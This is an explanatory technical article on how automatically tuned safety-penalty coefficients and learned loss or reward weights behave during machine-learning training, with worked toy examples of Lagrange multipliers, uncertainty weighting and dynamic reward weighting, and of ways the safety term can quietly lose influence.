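# Automatically tuned safety penalties: how they weaken during training and what prevents it

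## What a safety-penalty coefficient is and why it gets tuned automatically

A safety-penalty coefficient is a number that multiplies the score for unsafe behaviour in an AI model's training objective. It sets how much task performance must improve to outweigh a given amount of harm. Developers can fix the number by hand before training starts, or they can let an algorithm raise and lower it during training. The automatic method comes from safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error under safety limits. Researchers have since applied it to language models.

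The model being trained is called the *policy*. It gives a probability to every action a system might take or, in a language model, every response it might write. *Reward* is the score for doing the task well, which training tries to increase. *Cost* is the score for unsafe behaviour, which training should keep low. The *limit*, written d, is the highest cost the designer allows, and a policy that stays within every limit is *feasible*.

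*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built these parts for a chat model. (In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate network learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward.) Crowdworkers ranked responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks were used to train a cost model, a network that scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer gets both a higher reward and a higher cost than a refusal. The crowdworkers also agreed with one another more often when they judged the two qualities separately, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety,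 compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

### A weighted sum and a constrained problem

A developer has to combine the reward and cost scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum, in which training maximises the reward minus a fixed coefficient times the cost. The alternative is to treat cost as a constraint and find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping cost at or below a limit *d*. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses this constrained form for language models, with reward and cost both averaged over prompts and responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same formulation and lists newer variants that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

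OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, came with an example of the difference between fixed and automatically tuned penalties. A self-driving car earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the developer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the developer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

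In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind that release, Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain that a designer has no way to work out the correct coefficient from the desired level of safety, or at least none that anyone could check before training. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and with too severe a penalty the system may learn nothing.

### A worked example

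A toy problem illustrates both formulations. A policy picks its boldness, a number x between 0 and 1. The reward is x, the harm is x², and the limit on harm is 0.04. Since reward grows with x, the best policy is the boldest one the limit allows, where x² = 0.04 and so x = 0.2.

With the weighted sum, training maximises x − λx², where λ is the coefficient. The slope, 1 − 2λx, is zero at x = 1/(2λ), so λ must be 2.5 for the maximum to fall at x = 0.2. The most reward available under a harm limit d is √d, which near d = 0.04 grows by about 2.5 units for every unit of extra harm allowed. The right coefficient is therefore the exchange rate between harm and reward at the limit. This rate can be calculated by hand in a toy problem, but finding it for a neural network requires solving the problem itself.

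A developer who guesses a coefficient of 1 gets x = 0.5 and harm of 0.25, more than six times the limit of 0.04. The weighted sum doesn't include the limit, so the developer can't tell from it that the harm is too high.

A correct guess can also become wrong when the reward changes. Suppose the reward doubles to 2x while the coefficient stays at 2.5. The maximum of 2x − 2.5x² is at x = 0.4, where harm is 0.16. This is four times the permitted level, even though the developer changed neither the coefficient nor the definition of harm. The coefficient would have to rise to 5 to bring harm back to the permitted level.

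| Reward | Coefficient | Resulting x | Harm (limit 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| x | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2x | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2x | 5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Such changes are routine in reinforcement learning. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which discusses a coefficient on the randomness of a robot's actions, attributes them to the reward, whose size depends on the policy and so changes as the policy improves during training. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a coefficient on the KL divergence between successive policies, a measure of how far an update moves the output probabilities. They found it hard to choose one value that works across problems, or even within one problem as its characteristics change during learning.

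### The case against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) conclude in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for non-negotiable requirements. They give an example that no fixed coefficient solves. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. The cosine falls as x grows, so the answer is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x. This function is concave, meaning it bulges upwards between its ends, so its minimum is at one end or the other. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, so the two ends tie when λ is exactly 1. Any coefficient below 1 sends x to π/2, which breaks the limit by as much as possible, while any coefficient above 1 sends x to 0, where the limit is met but cos x is at its largest.

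The constrained problem does have a correct multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²), which is about 0.204 for ε = 0.2. But a developer who fixed the coefficient at this value in advance would still get x = π/2. The boldness example avoids this problem because it is convex. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems, the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective when the coefficient equals the multiplier. There is no such guarantee for neural networks.

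*Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (Degrave and Korshunova, 2021) uses a curve to explain the general point behind the cosine problem. The curve contains every achievable pair of losses for which neither loss can improve unless the other gets worse. Training on a weighted sum of the losses leads to a point on this curve. If the curve is convex, a small change in the weight moves that point slightly, but if it is concave, training always ends at one end of the curve and the weight only influences which end. Engineers seldom plot the two losses against each other, so they are likely to blame a sensitive setting and keep tuning. Nobody can draw the full curve for a practical network, so it is also hard to show that a particular safety run has this problem.

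Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it takes repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its weights to stay active. They searched by bisection, trying a coefficient between the last one that was too weak and the last one that was too strong, with a tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven complete runs. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, which was within tolerance but still over the limit.

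In earlier experiments from the same group, the response to the coefficient was far less smooth. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, trained a larger image classifier. More than 80% of it stayed active as the penalty rose through several orders of magnitude, then the share dropped suddenly below 40%. When they stated the target as a limit, training reached it across a wide range of values. A limit such as "at most half the weights" is also easy to understand before training begins, unlike a coefficient of 0.221.

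A third comparison may overstate the advantage of automatic tuning. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients, and none hit 70%; 14 left the average between 50% and 54%, and six raised it to 75% or higher. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an automatically adjusted coefficient, and 15 reached 70%. Accuracy there was 84%, against 74% for the nearest fixed value. But the automatic coefficient settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values of 1 and 2.15, and they acknowledge that a finer sweep may well have found a fixed coefficient that works. The experiment does show that the step size was much easier to choose than a fixed coefficient.

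None of these experiments involves harm. Their results apply to safety because the mathematics of a limit is the same for any quantity, but they don't show how big the benefit would be in a large language model.

A fixed penalty also reduces accountability. Compliance is no longer part of the problem that training solves, and a team can relax the requirement without appearing to. In the boldness example, lowering the coefficient from 2.5 to 1 produces exactly the same policy as raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.25. But a developer who raises the limit has changed a stated safety requirement and may have to defend the change, while lowering the coefficient can pass for ordinary tuning among colleagues.

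Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more exact than the problem warrants. Penalties also fit existing training code, and moderate tuning often gives adequate results. They also acknowledge that constrained training is harder to get right because the measurements are noisy and the coefficient can oscillate or diverge. The usual remedy, damped updates, adds new settings to tune, and even the cosine problem needs damping before the automatic method converges. A policy can also meet a limit on the training data and violate it in use, although fixed penalties are no better at preventing this. They claim only that these difficulties do not justify turning a firm requirement into a trade-off. The cosine problem supports that claim well, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular tuner.

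### Handing the coefficient to an algorithm

With automatic tuning, the developer sets a limit instead of a coefficient, and an algorithm looks for the coefficient that achieves the limit. This coefficient is usually a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while there is *slack*, meaning that the measured cost is below the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. In the two settings that Ramirez and colleagues timed, constrained training took only 5.2% and 1.6% longer per run than penalised training.

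For language models, the most direct comparison with hand-set weights comes from Dai and colleagues, who trained a seven-billion-parameter model with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the automatically adjusted version on both objectives, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is decent evidence that automation beats a coarse sweep, though an untested weight such as 1.5 or 3 might have come closer. Their better-known result, a fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, is weaker evidence about the coefficient because it came after three rounds of training, with new preference data in every round and prompts from deliberate attacks on the model in the later ones.

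*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, replaces a fixed penalty with a multiplier for similar reasons. According to the paper, a fixed penalty is sensitive to its hand-chosen weight and can keep favouring high-reward behaviour that exceeds the cost budget.

Some tuners adjust the coefficient to meet a target other than a harm limit. Schulman and colleagues also tested a coefficient that adapts to a target for KL divergence, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* adjusts its coefficient to keep the policy sufficiently random. When developers rely on such a coefficient for safety, harm can increase even if the tuner meets its target perfectly.

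### Three kinds of drift

An algorithm that can raise a coefficient can also lower it without a developer making an edit that a colleague might question. *Drift* is an unintended decrease in the safety term's actual influence on training. Its three kinds leave different traces in the training records.

In the boldness example, the coefficient falls from 2.5 to 1 and harm rises from 0.04 to 0.25. But many falls are harmless. A coefficient that starts at 5 holds x at 0.1 and harm at 0.01, well inside the limit, and should fall to 2.5. Dai and colleagues report a smaller multiplier once their model met its constraint, and they count this as a strength of the method because it avoids needless caution. Telling harmful falls from harmless ones requires looking at the harm as well as the coefficient.

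**The coefficient holds, but its effect falls.** In the doubled-reward example, λ stays at 2.5 while x moves to 0.4 and harm reaches 0.16. A plot of the coefficient shows a flat line, even though the *effective weight*, the safety term's share of each update to the model, has shrunk. *SAW* (2026), a method for training language models on several rewards at once, starts from the related observation that simply combining the rewards hides an imbalance between them that changes during training. A tuner that acts on measured harm would respond to the doubled reward by raising λ to 5, but one that acts on some other quantity may leave it unchanged.

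**The tuner adjusts the coefficient to fit the measured harm, even when the measurement is wrong.** Suppose the cost model starts scoring harm at a quarter of its true size during training. The tuner now adjusts the coefficient until x²/4, rather than x², equals 0.04. This happens at a coefficient of 5, which gives x = 0.4 and a true harm of 0.16. The run looks excellent because the measured cost is exactly at the limit and the coefficient is twice as high as the original problem required.

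Ray and colleagues discuss a broader form of this worry, that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and they conjecture that a rule such as not striking people will carry over between tasks more easily than a task reward does. But learned cost functions make mistakes. The cost model of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round of training, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third.

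## Loss weights learned by gradient descent

The simplest way to tune the weight on a loss automatically is to treat it as another parameter of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the *loss*, a number that measures error, and it can adjust the weights on the separate losses in the same way. But it can then lower the total by shrinking the weight on a large loss, which is usually easier than shrinking the loss itself.

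### Free weights and softmax weights

Suppose training minimises w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, where L₁ is the task loss, L₂ is the safety loss and both are positive. The derivative of this total with respect to w₂ is L₂, so a step of gradient descent replaces w₂ with w₂ − ηL₂, where η is the step size. The safety weight therefore falls at every step, and the task weight falls in the same way. If the developer forbids negative weights, both weights end at zero, and if they start equal, the weight on the larger loss gets there first. For example, suppose the task loss stays at 0.1 and the safety loss at 1.0, both weights start at 1 and the step size is 0.1. The safety weight reaches zero after 10 steps and the task weight after 100. During the 90 steps in between, the network trains on the task alone.

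Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, warn that weights learned this way quickly converge to zero. Song, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Supervised Surface-Related Multiple Suppression*, describe the same hazard for a learnable scale used to train a network that removes echoes from seismic recordings. They add extra echoes to a recording, multiplied by the scale, and train the network to recover the original. If the scale is zero, there is nothing to remove and the error vanishes. They prevent this with a second loss that pulls the scale towards 0.5, a number they still have to choose by hand.

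A common repair is to make the weights sum to one. Each loss gets a free number aᵢ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights: wᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ). The total is then a weighted average of the losses, L̄ = Σⱼ wⱼLⱼ. Raising aᵢ raises wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and lowers every other wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on the average gives

∂L̄/∂aᵢ = wᵢ(Lᵢ − L̄).

Gradient descent subtracts this derivative, which shifts weight from losses above the average to those below it. If the losses stay constant, all the weight eventually moves to the smallest one. For example, with a safety loss of 1.0, another loss of 0.1 and equal weights, the average is 0.55 and the derivatives are +0.225 and −0.225, respectively. One step of size 1 reduces the safety weight from 50% to 39%, and after seven steps it is below 10%.

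The shift slows down as either weight approaches zero. The free numbers move at a speed proportional to the product of the two weights, and the weights respond to them in the same proportion, so the weights move at a speed proportional to the square of that product. This gives the safety term little protection, because recovery slows down too. If the safety loss later becomes the smaller of the two, a safety term with 1% of the weight starts to regain influence about 640 times more slowly than one with 50%, for the same gap between the losses.

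### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall and colleagues kept the weights from collapsing by charging a price for low ones. Their network looked at a single street photograph and predicted the type of object at each pixel, the boundaries between individual objects, and the distance to the camera. These errors come in different units, and some labels are noisier than others. For each task they assumed that the true labels scatter around the network's prediction in a bell curve with variance σ². Maximising the likelihood of the labels then means minimising, for each task,

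L/(2σ²) + log σ,

where L is the squared error. A large σ shrinks the first term but raises the second.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives −L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L. The weight on the loss, 1/(2σ²), is therefore 1/(2L). The formula for classification has L/σ² in place of L/(2σ²) but gives the same weight. An easy loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 5, and a safety loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.5.

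| Easy loss | Safety loss | Weight on easy loss | Weight on safety loss | Safety's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |

A developer who plots only the safety weight sees a flat line at 0.5 in all three rows.

Substituting σ² = L into the formula turns each task's term into ½ + ½ log L, so the objective is a sum of log losses and only proportional improvements count. Halving the easy loss from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the objective exactly as much as halving the safety loss from 1.0 to 0.5, although the second change removes ten times as much error. Because the logarithm has no lower bound, the objective can keep falling as long as the easy loss keeps shrinking.

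The ratio of the weights overstates the damage to the safety term, since small losses usually have small gradients. Suppose both terms are yes-or-no predictions scored by −log p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. The gradient with respect to the network's raw output has size 1 − p, which is 0.63 for a safety loss of 1.0 and 0.095 for an easy task's loss of 0.1. Without weights, the safety gradient is 6.6 times as large as the easy one. Uncertainty weighting, with weights of 0.5 and 5, changes the sizes to 0.32 and 0.48, so the easy task has the larger gradient even though the network has nearly mastered it.

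This behaviour makes sense for the problem Kendall and colleagues set out to solve, which was to discount label noise that no amount of training can remove. But the formula estimates that noise from the current loss, which also includes mistakes the network could still learn to avoid. A safety loss of 1.0 gets the same weight whether the labels contradict one another or the network hasn't learned to recognise disguised harmful requests. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, found a hint of this confusion in a toy example, where the weights depended on the model's complexity as well as on the noise. Safety labels do contain real noise, as the disagreements among Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers show, but even a perfect estimate of it would not measure how important it is to prevent harm.

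The method has done well in multi-task learning, the setting it was designed for. Kendall and colleagues compared learned weights with a grid of fixed ones on two pairs of tasks. The learned weights gave depth errors of 0.533 and 0.539 pixels, compared with 0.573 and 0.600 for the best fixed weights. In *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs Improves Generalization*, Graziani, Otálora and colleagues (2020) found the method the most stable of the weighting strategies they tried for a tumour classifier with several competing losses.

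The weights settle at the values given by the formula 1/(2L), but they can take a long time to get there. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained an image network from two sets of initial loss weights, one at the usual default and one copied from the end of an earlier run. The two sets took about 100 epochs, a quarter of the training, to converge. An arbitrary starting value can therefore determine how heavily a safety term is weighted early in a run.

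Kirchdorfer and colleagues removed the delay by computing the inverse losses directly and passing them through a softmax with an adjustable temperature. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, but the method still favours the easier objective, as learned weights do. At a temperature of 20, which suited one of their networks, an easy loss of 0.1 and a safety loss of 1.0 would get weights of 61% and 39%. If the easy loss then fell to 0.01, the safety weight would fall to 0.7%.

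### Comparisons with well-tuned fixed weights

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether adaptive weighting helps at all. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialised optimisers with the plain sum of the losses on image classification and reinforcement learning. None consistently beat the sum once the sum was combined with standard techniques such as early stopping and dropout. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialised methods work partly by reducing overfitting. The comparison left out uncertainty weighting, so it is only indirect evidence about that method.

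In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models from English into two languages at once. They varied the fixed share of French from 10% to 90% and plotted the trade-off curve. Every adaptive method landed on that curve, so none improved on a fixed split. When they paired French with Romanian, for which they had far less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 beat all the adaptive methods on new text. They also traced some of the gains in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Varying the learning rate over a coarse grid changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed.

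Adaptive methods matter for safety because they pick a point on the trade-off curve using loss sizes or gradients, which don't necessarily reflect how much harm is acceptable. A developer who sweeps fixed weights can see the curve and choose the point directly. The update rule makes drift possible, but the adaptive weights barely moved in most of the runs by Xin and colleagues.

The later benchmark by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, which compared each method with separate single-task networks on street scenes, was more favorable to adaptive weights. With one architecture, tuned fixed weights fell short of the single-task networks by 1.9%, the inverse-loss softmax by 4.4% and ordinary uncertainty weighting by 9.0%. With a larger architecture, the figures were 2.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%, with overlapping error bars. Fixed weights also take more computation to find. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 36 combinations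 for three tasks, and the number grows rapidly with each added task. None of these experiments had a safety objective, and a project with one task loss and one safety loss has only one ratio to sweep.

Gradient-balancing methods set weights from the size or direction of each loss's gradient. GradNorm, which Xin and colleagues included in their tests, also learns its weights by gradient descent, but its objective is to reduce the mismatch between the sizes of the weighted gradients, with larger gradients for tasks that have made less progress. It therefore lacks the built-in pull towards small losses. MGDA, another method in both 2022 studies, chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, it gives 90% of the weight to the shorter. These methods usually need a separate gradient for every task, which cut training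 speed in the translation experiments from about 12 steps per second to 5.

### Weights trained by ascent

Updating the weights by gradient ascent, while the network's parameters still descend, reverses the preference for easy objectives. Each weight w becomes w + ηL, so the largest loss gains weight fastest. Researchers use such self-adaptive weights in physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. The weights grow fastest at the points where the network violates the equation most, which pushes training to reduce the error there.

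Ascent has its own defect, because a positive loss can only push its weight up. A safety loss that has reached an acceptable level keeps gaining weight, and so does one that can't fall further because its labels contradict one another. In the boldness example from the previous section, the policy settles at x = 1/(2λ), the harm is x² and the limit is 0.04. Let λ start at 1 and rise by the current harm at every step. It reaches the correct value, 2.5, after about 20 steps but keeps rising, to 5 after about 165 steps and to 10 after about 1,300. By then x has dropped from 0.2 to 0.05, and the policy has given up three quarters of the reward that the limit allowed. Subtracting the limit from the harm in each update, as the Lagrange multiplier method does, would stop the rise at 2.5.

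Making the weights sum to one prevents them from growing forever, but gradient ascent then moves all the weight to the objective with the largest loss. If the task loss is larger than the safety loss, ascent takes weight away from safety.

### Learned reward weights for language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can favour the easier objective even when the reward weights are fixed. *COPO* (2025) describes models trained on one reward for correct reasoning and another for the right format. Formatting is much easier, so the model quickly learns to format its answers and neglects the reasoning. Changing the weights can also reduce safety. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares three chat models that differ only in whether 0%, 10% or 30% of the weight went to a reward that predicts whether users will react with a heart. Safety scores fell by similar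 amounts at 10% and 30%.

The signs are reversed for rewards because training pushes rewards up. A rule that adds weight to a high or rising reward resembles descent on a loss, while one that adds weight to a low reward resembles ascent.

*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight towards whichever reward is improving fastest. It multiplies each weight by exp(ηQ), where Q is the latest gain in a smoothed, cautious estimate of the reward, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The aim is to steer training away from rewards that have stopped improving. But if the weights update at every step, the gains accumulate, so each weight depends on its reward's total improvement since the start. A reward that improved early and then levelled off therefore keeps its extra weight until others catch up, while a safety reward that never improved stays at a low weight. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open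 model, averaged 50.0 over seven benchmarks with this method and 48.5 with equal fixed weights. The benchmarks cover instruction following, knowledge, coding, writing and chat, and none measures harm.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to set the reward weights. An objective gains weight when its gradient is large and points the same way as the sum of all the gradients. In the paper's mathematics runs, this helped the harder goal. The weight on short answers dropped from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. But a safety reward that conflicts with the task could lose weight. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1), so their sum is (2, 1). The dot product of each gradient with this sum gives the task a score of 6 and safety a score of −1.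 With a step size of 0.1, the ratio of the safety weight to the task weight would halve at every update.

Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes have a finite sum. The bound rules out a complete collapse but still allows a severe one. With two objectives, gradients no longer than 1 and step sizes that sum to 1, the ratio can grow about 55-fold. They also tested the method on database code that had to return correct results and resist malicious input. It gave the best trade-off of the approaches compared, which is encouraging for security, but the test used a constant learning rate, which doesn't meet the proof's condition.

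By contrast, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) favours rewards with room to improve. It multiplies each preset weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its maximum and γ sets the strength. This formula sets the weights, which are not learned, but they shift in the same direction as under gradient ascent. A safety reward therefore keeps most of its weight while it is low and loses most of it as it nears its maximum. Suppose 98% of responses are safe and 50% are correct. With equal preset weights and γ = 0.75, a setting used in the paper, correctness would get about 11 times the weight of safety, even if a 2% rate of harm were far too high.

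Their results show a mild version of this. On mathematics problems, their method was more accurate than a fixed-weight method in 12 of 15 comparisons, but in 10 of the 15, more of its answers exceeded the length budget, which was the easier objective. The overruns never passed 1.7%. Wang and colleagues state that nothing in the method forces a satisfied objective to stay satisfied. If safety deteriorated, its weight would rise again, but no stated limit determines where the two would balance.

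*SAW* doesn't consistently follow either direction, because it gives more weight to rewards that vary more relative to their average. If a safe response earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0, this relative spread is 7 when 2% of responses are safe, 1 when half are, and 0.14 when 98% are. The spread is zero when no response is safe, so a safety reward can lose its weight when the model always fails as well as when it almost always succeeds.

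Of these methods, the one in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) is closest to true ascent. It trains a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", while an adversary selects which mixtures the model practises. The adversary moves towards the mixtures on which the model currently scores worst, within fixed bounds on the adversary's settings. The method gave the best set of trade-offs on most of the tasks tested and took less than half the training time of the fastest alternative. However, the adversary does not prioritise safety, so if the model scores worst on mostly helpful mixtures, it will practise those.

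*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports the broadest test, comparing nine weighting algorithms on small language models. In 19 of 30 runs on mathematics problems, accuracy fell well below its peak while brevity or clarity improved. GradNorm didn't prevent this. On both Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison, accuracy ended at least 10 percentage points below its peak under GradNorm, and it fell by as much as 42 points under MGDA. The choice of model mattered more than the algorithm, since 18 of the 19 cases came from those two models.

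Lu and Jiang explain the falls through covariance, a measure of whether two scores rise and fall together. To a first approximation, a small update improves an objective only if responses with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. Suppose the safety reward has variance 1, the task reward has variance 4 and their covariance is −1. With equal weights, safety's covariance with the combined score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so safety stalls while the task reward improves. If the weights shift to 60% task and 40% safety, the covariance becomes −0.2 and safety gets worse, even though it still has a substantial positive weight. The rule holds only for single updates and does not account for some of the long declines in Lu and Jiang's experiments.

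The proposed remedy, COVER, raises a weight whenever this covariance is below a target and never lowers it. On one model it raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. The target in that run was so high that the covariance never reached it. The weight on accuracy therefore rose at every step, reaching 74% of the total, and the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86. COVER also failed to stop a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and left out most of the content.

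## Lagrange multipliers driven by a safety limit

Unlike the weighting rules in the previous section, a Lagrange multiplier depends on how much harm the developer will accept, because its update compares the measured cost with the limit the developer sets. This removes the bias towards easy objectives, but it also lowers the penalty coefficient whenever the measured cost is below the limit.

### The min-max problem

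The method combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

R − λ(C − d),

where R and C are the policy's average reward and average cost. The aim is to find the policy that makes this expression as large as possible when λ, which can't be negative, takes whatever value makes it smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, C − d is positive, and a high enough λ can push the expression as low as one likes. If the policy respects the limit, C − d is zero or negative, so the smallest value comes at λ = 0 and equals the reward. The winner is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward, which is the answer to the constrained problem.

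An algorithm can't try every λ on every policy, so it works in the opposite order. It holds λ still and trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost. Then it measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is the step size. The Lagrangian changes with λ at the rate −(C − d), so this step moves λ in the direction that lowers it. The maximum with zero keeps λ from turning negative, which would pay the policy for doing harm. The update goes by the name *dual ascent*, because textbooks usually reverse the signs, and λ then climbs.

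Training a policy to completion before every update of λ would take too much compute for a large model. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a common alternative is to update the policy and λ in parallel, with the policy changing faster.

The boldness example shows the update without that complication. The reward is x, the harm is x² and the limit is 0.04. For a given λ, the best response is x = 1/(2λ), or x = 1 if λ is 0.5 or less. λ starts at 0.5, and the step size is 5.

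| Step | λ | x | Harm (limit 0.04) | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.0000 | +4.80 |
| 1 | 5.30 | 0.094 | 0.0089 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 5.14 | 0.097 | 0.0094 | −0.15 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 0.124 | 0.0155 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 3.04 | 0.164 | 0.0270 | −0.06 |
| 30 | 2.63 | 0.190 | 0.0362 | −0.02 |
| 40 | 2.52 | 0.198 | 0.0392 | −0.004 |

At the start the policy is as bold as it can be, and harm exceeds the limit by 0.96. One update takes λ to 5.3, about twice the correct value of 2.5. The policy retreats well inside the limit, and λ then drifts down for some 40 steps. (With a policy that learns slowly, an overshoot like this can turn into lasting oscillation.)

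λ rises much faster than it falls because harm can exceed the limit by up to 0.96 but can fall below it by at most 0.04. Whenever the cost can't be negative, λ falls by at most ηd per step. This asymmetry favours safety, but a developer loses it by using a cost that can go far below zero, such as a cost model's score.

### Why the policy uses its whole allowance

The update stops changing λ only when the cost equals the limit, or when the cost is below the limit and λ is already zero. In both cases λ(C − d) = 0, which is called *complementary slackness*. A policy that would gain reward by doing more harm therefore ends up exactly at the limit. In the table, harm at step 1 is less than a quarter of the permitted level, and the falling multiplier lets it more than quadruple over the next 39 steps.

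This is the intended result if the limit is the amount of harm the developers are actually willing to accept. A robotics team that has decided on an acceptable collision rate wants the most useful robot that meets it. In the example, holding harm at its step-1 level would cut the reward from 0.2 to 0.094.

The same behaviour is a problem if the developer chose the limit as a rough ceiling and hoped that training would reduce harm further. Dual ascent never keeps harm below the limit for long unless doing so sacrifices no reward. A developer who wants less harm has to lower d. At a limit of 0.01, λ settles at 5 and the reward at 0.1. The settled λ helps the developer choose d because it is the exchange rate between harm and reward. When it is low, reducing harm further would sacrifice little reward.

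A falling λ is therefore drift only if the slack that caused it was not real, or if the policy was not meant to use that slack.

### A multiplier at zero

If the measured cost stays below the limit long enough, λ reaches zero and the safety term vanishes from the objective. This may be a success if the reward alone leads to safe behaviour, or if the limit is so loose that the policy would never exceed it. But λ also falls to zero when the cost measurement misses the harm.

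Suppose the boldness run has settled at λ = 2.5 when the cost model starts to score everything as harmless. The measured slack is now 0.04, the largest possible, so λ falls by 0.2 per step. After 10 steps, λ is 0.5 and the policy is at x = 1. After 13 steps, λ is zero. True harm is 25 times the limit, but the training log shows a multiplier of zero and a measured cost well below the limit, as it would if training had succeeded.

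By complementary slackness, a multiplier that stays at zero implies that the policy has nothing to gain from breaking the limit. That is hard to believe if an earlier run without a penalty became harmful, so the developer should check the policy with a measurement that the tuner doesn't use, such as human labels. The policy may still be safe, because one that has almost stopped producing harmful responses can sample them too rarely to learn that they increase its reward, and so stay safe for a while with no penalty.

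If the training prompts or scenes rarely give the policy a chance to do harm, even an accurate cost model will detect little harm, and λ will fall as it would with a faulty score.

### Zero duality gap

Dual ascent searches for the λ that minimises D(λ), the highest value the Lagrangian can reach when λ is fixed. In the boldness example, D(λ) = 1/(4λ) + 0.04λ for any λ of at least 0.5, and its minimum is 0.2, at λ = 2.5. The best feasible policy also has a reward of 0.2, so the *duality gap*, the difference between the minimum of D and the best feasible reward, is zero. Searching over λ therefore gives the same optimal value as solving the constrained problem directly. When the gap is positive, no multiplier reproduces the constrained solution.

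The cosine problem from the first section, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.2, has a positive duality gap. The best feasible x gives a cosine of 0.98, but the dual search reaches 0.80, at λ = 1.

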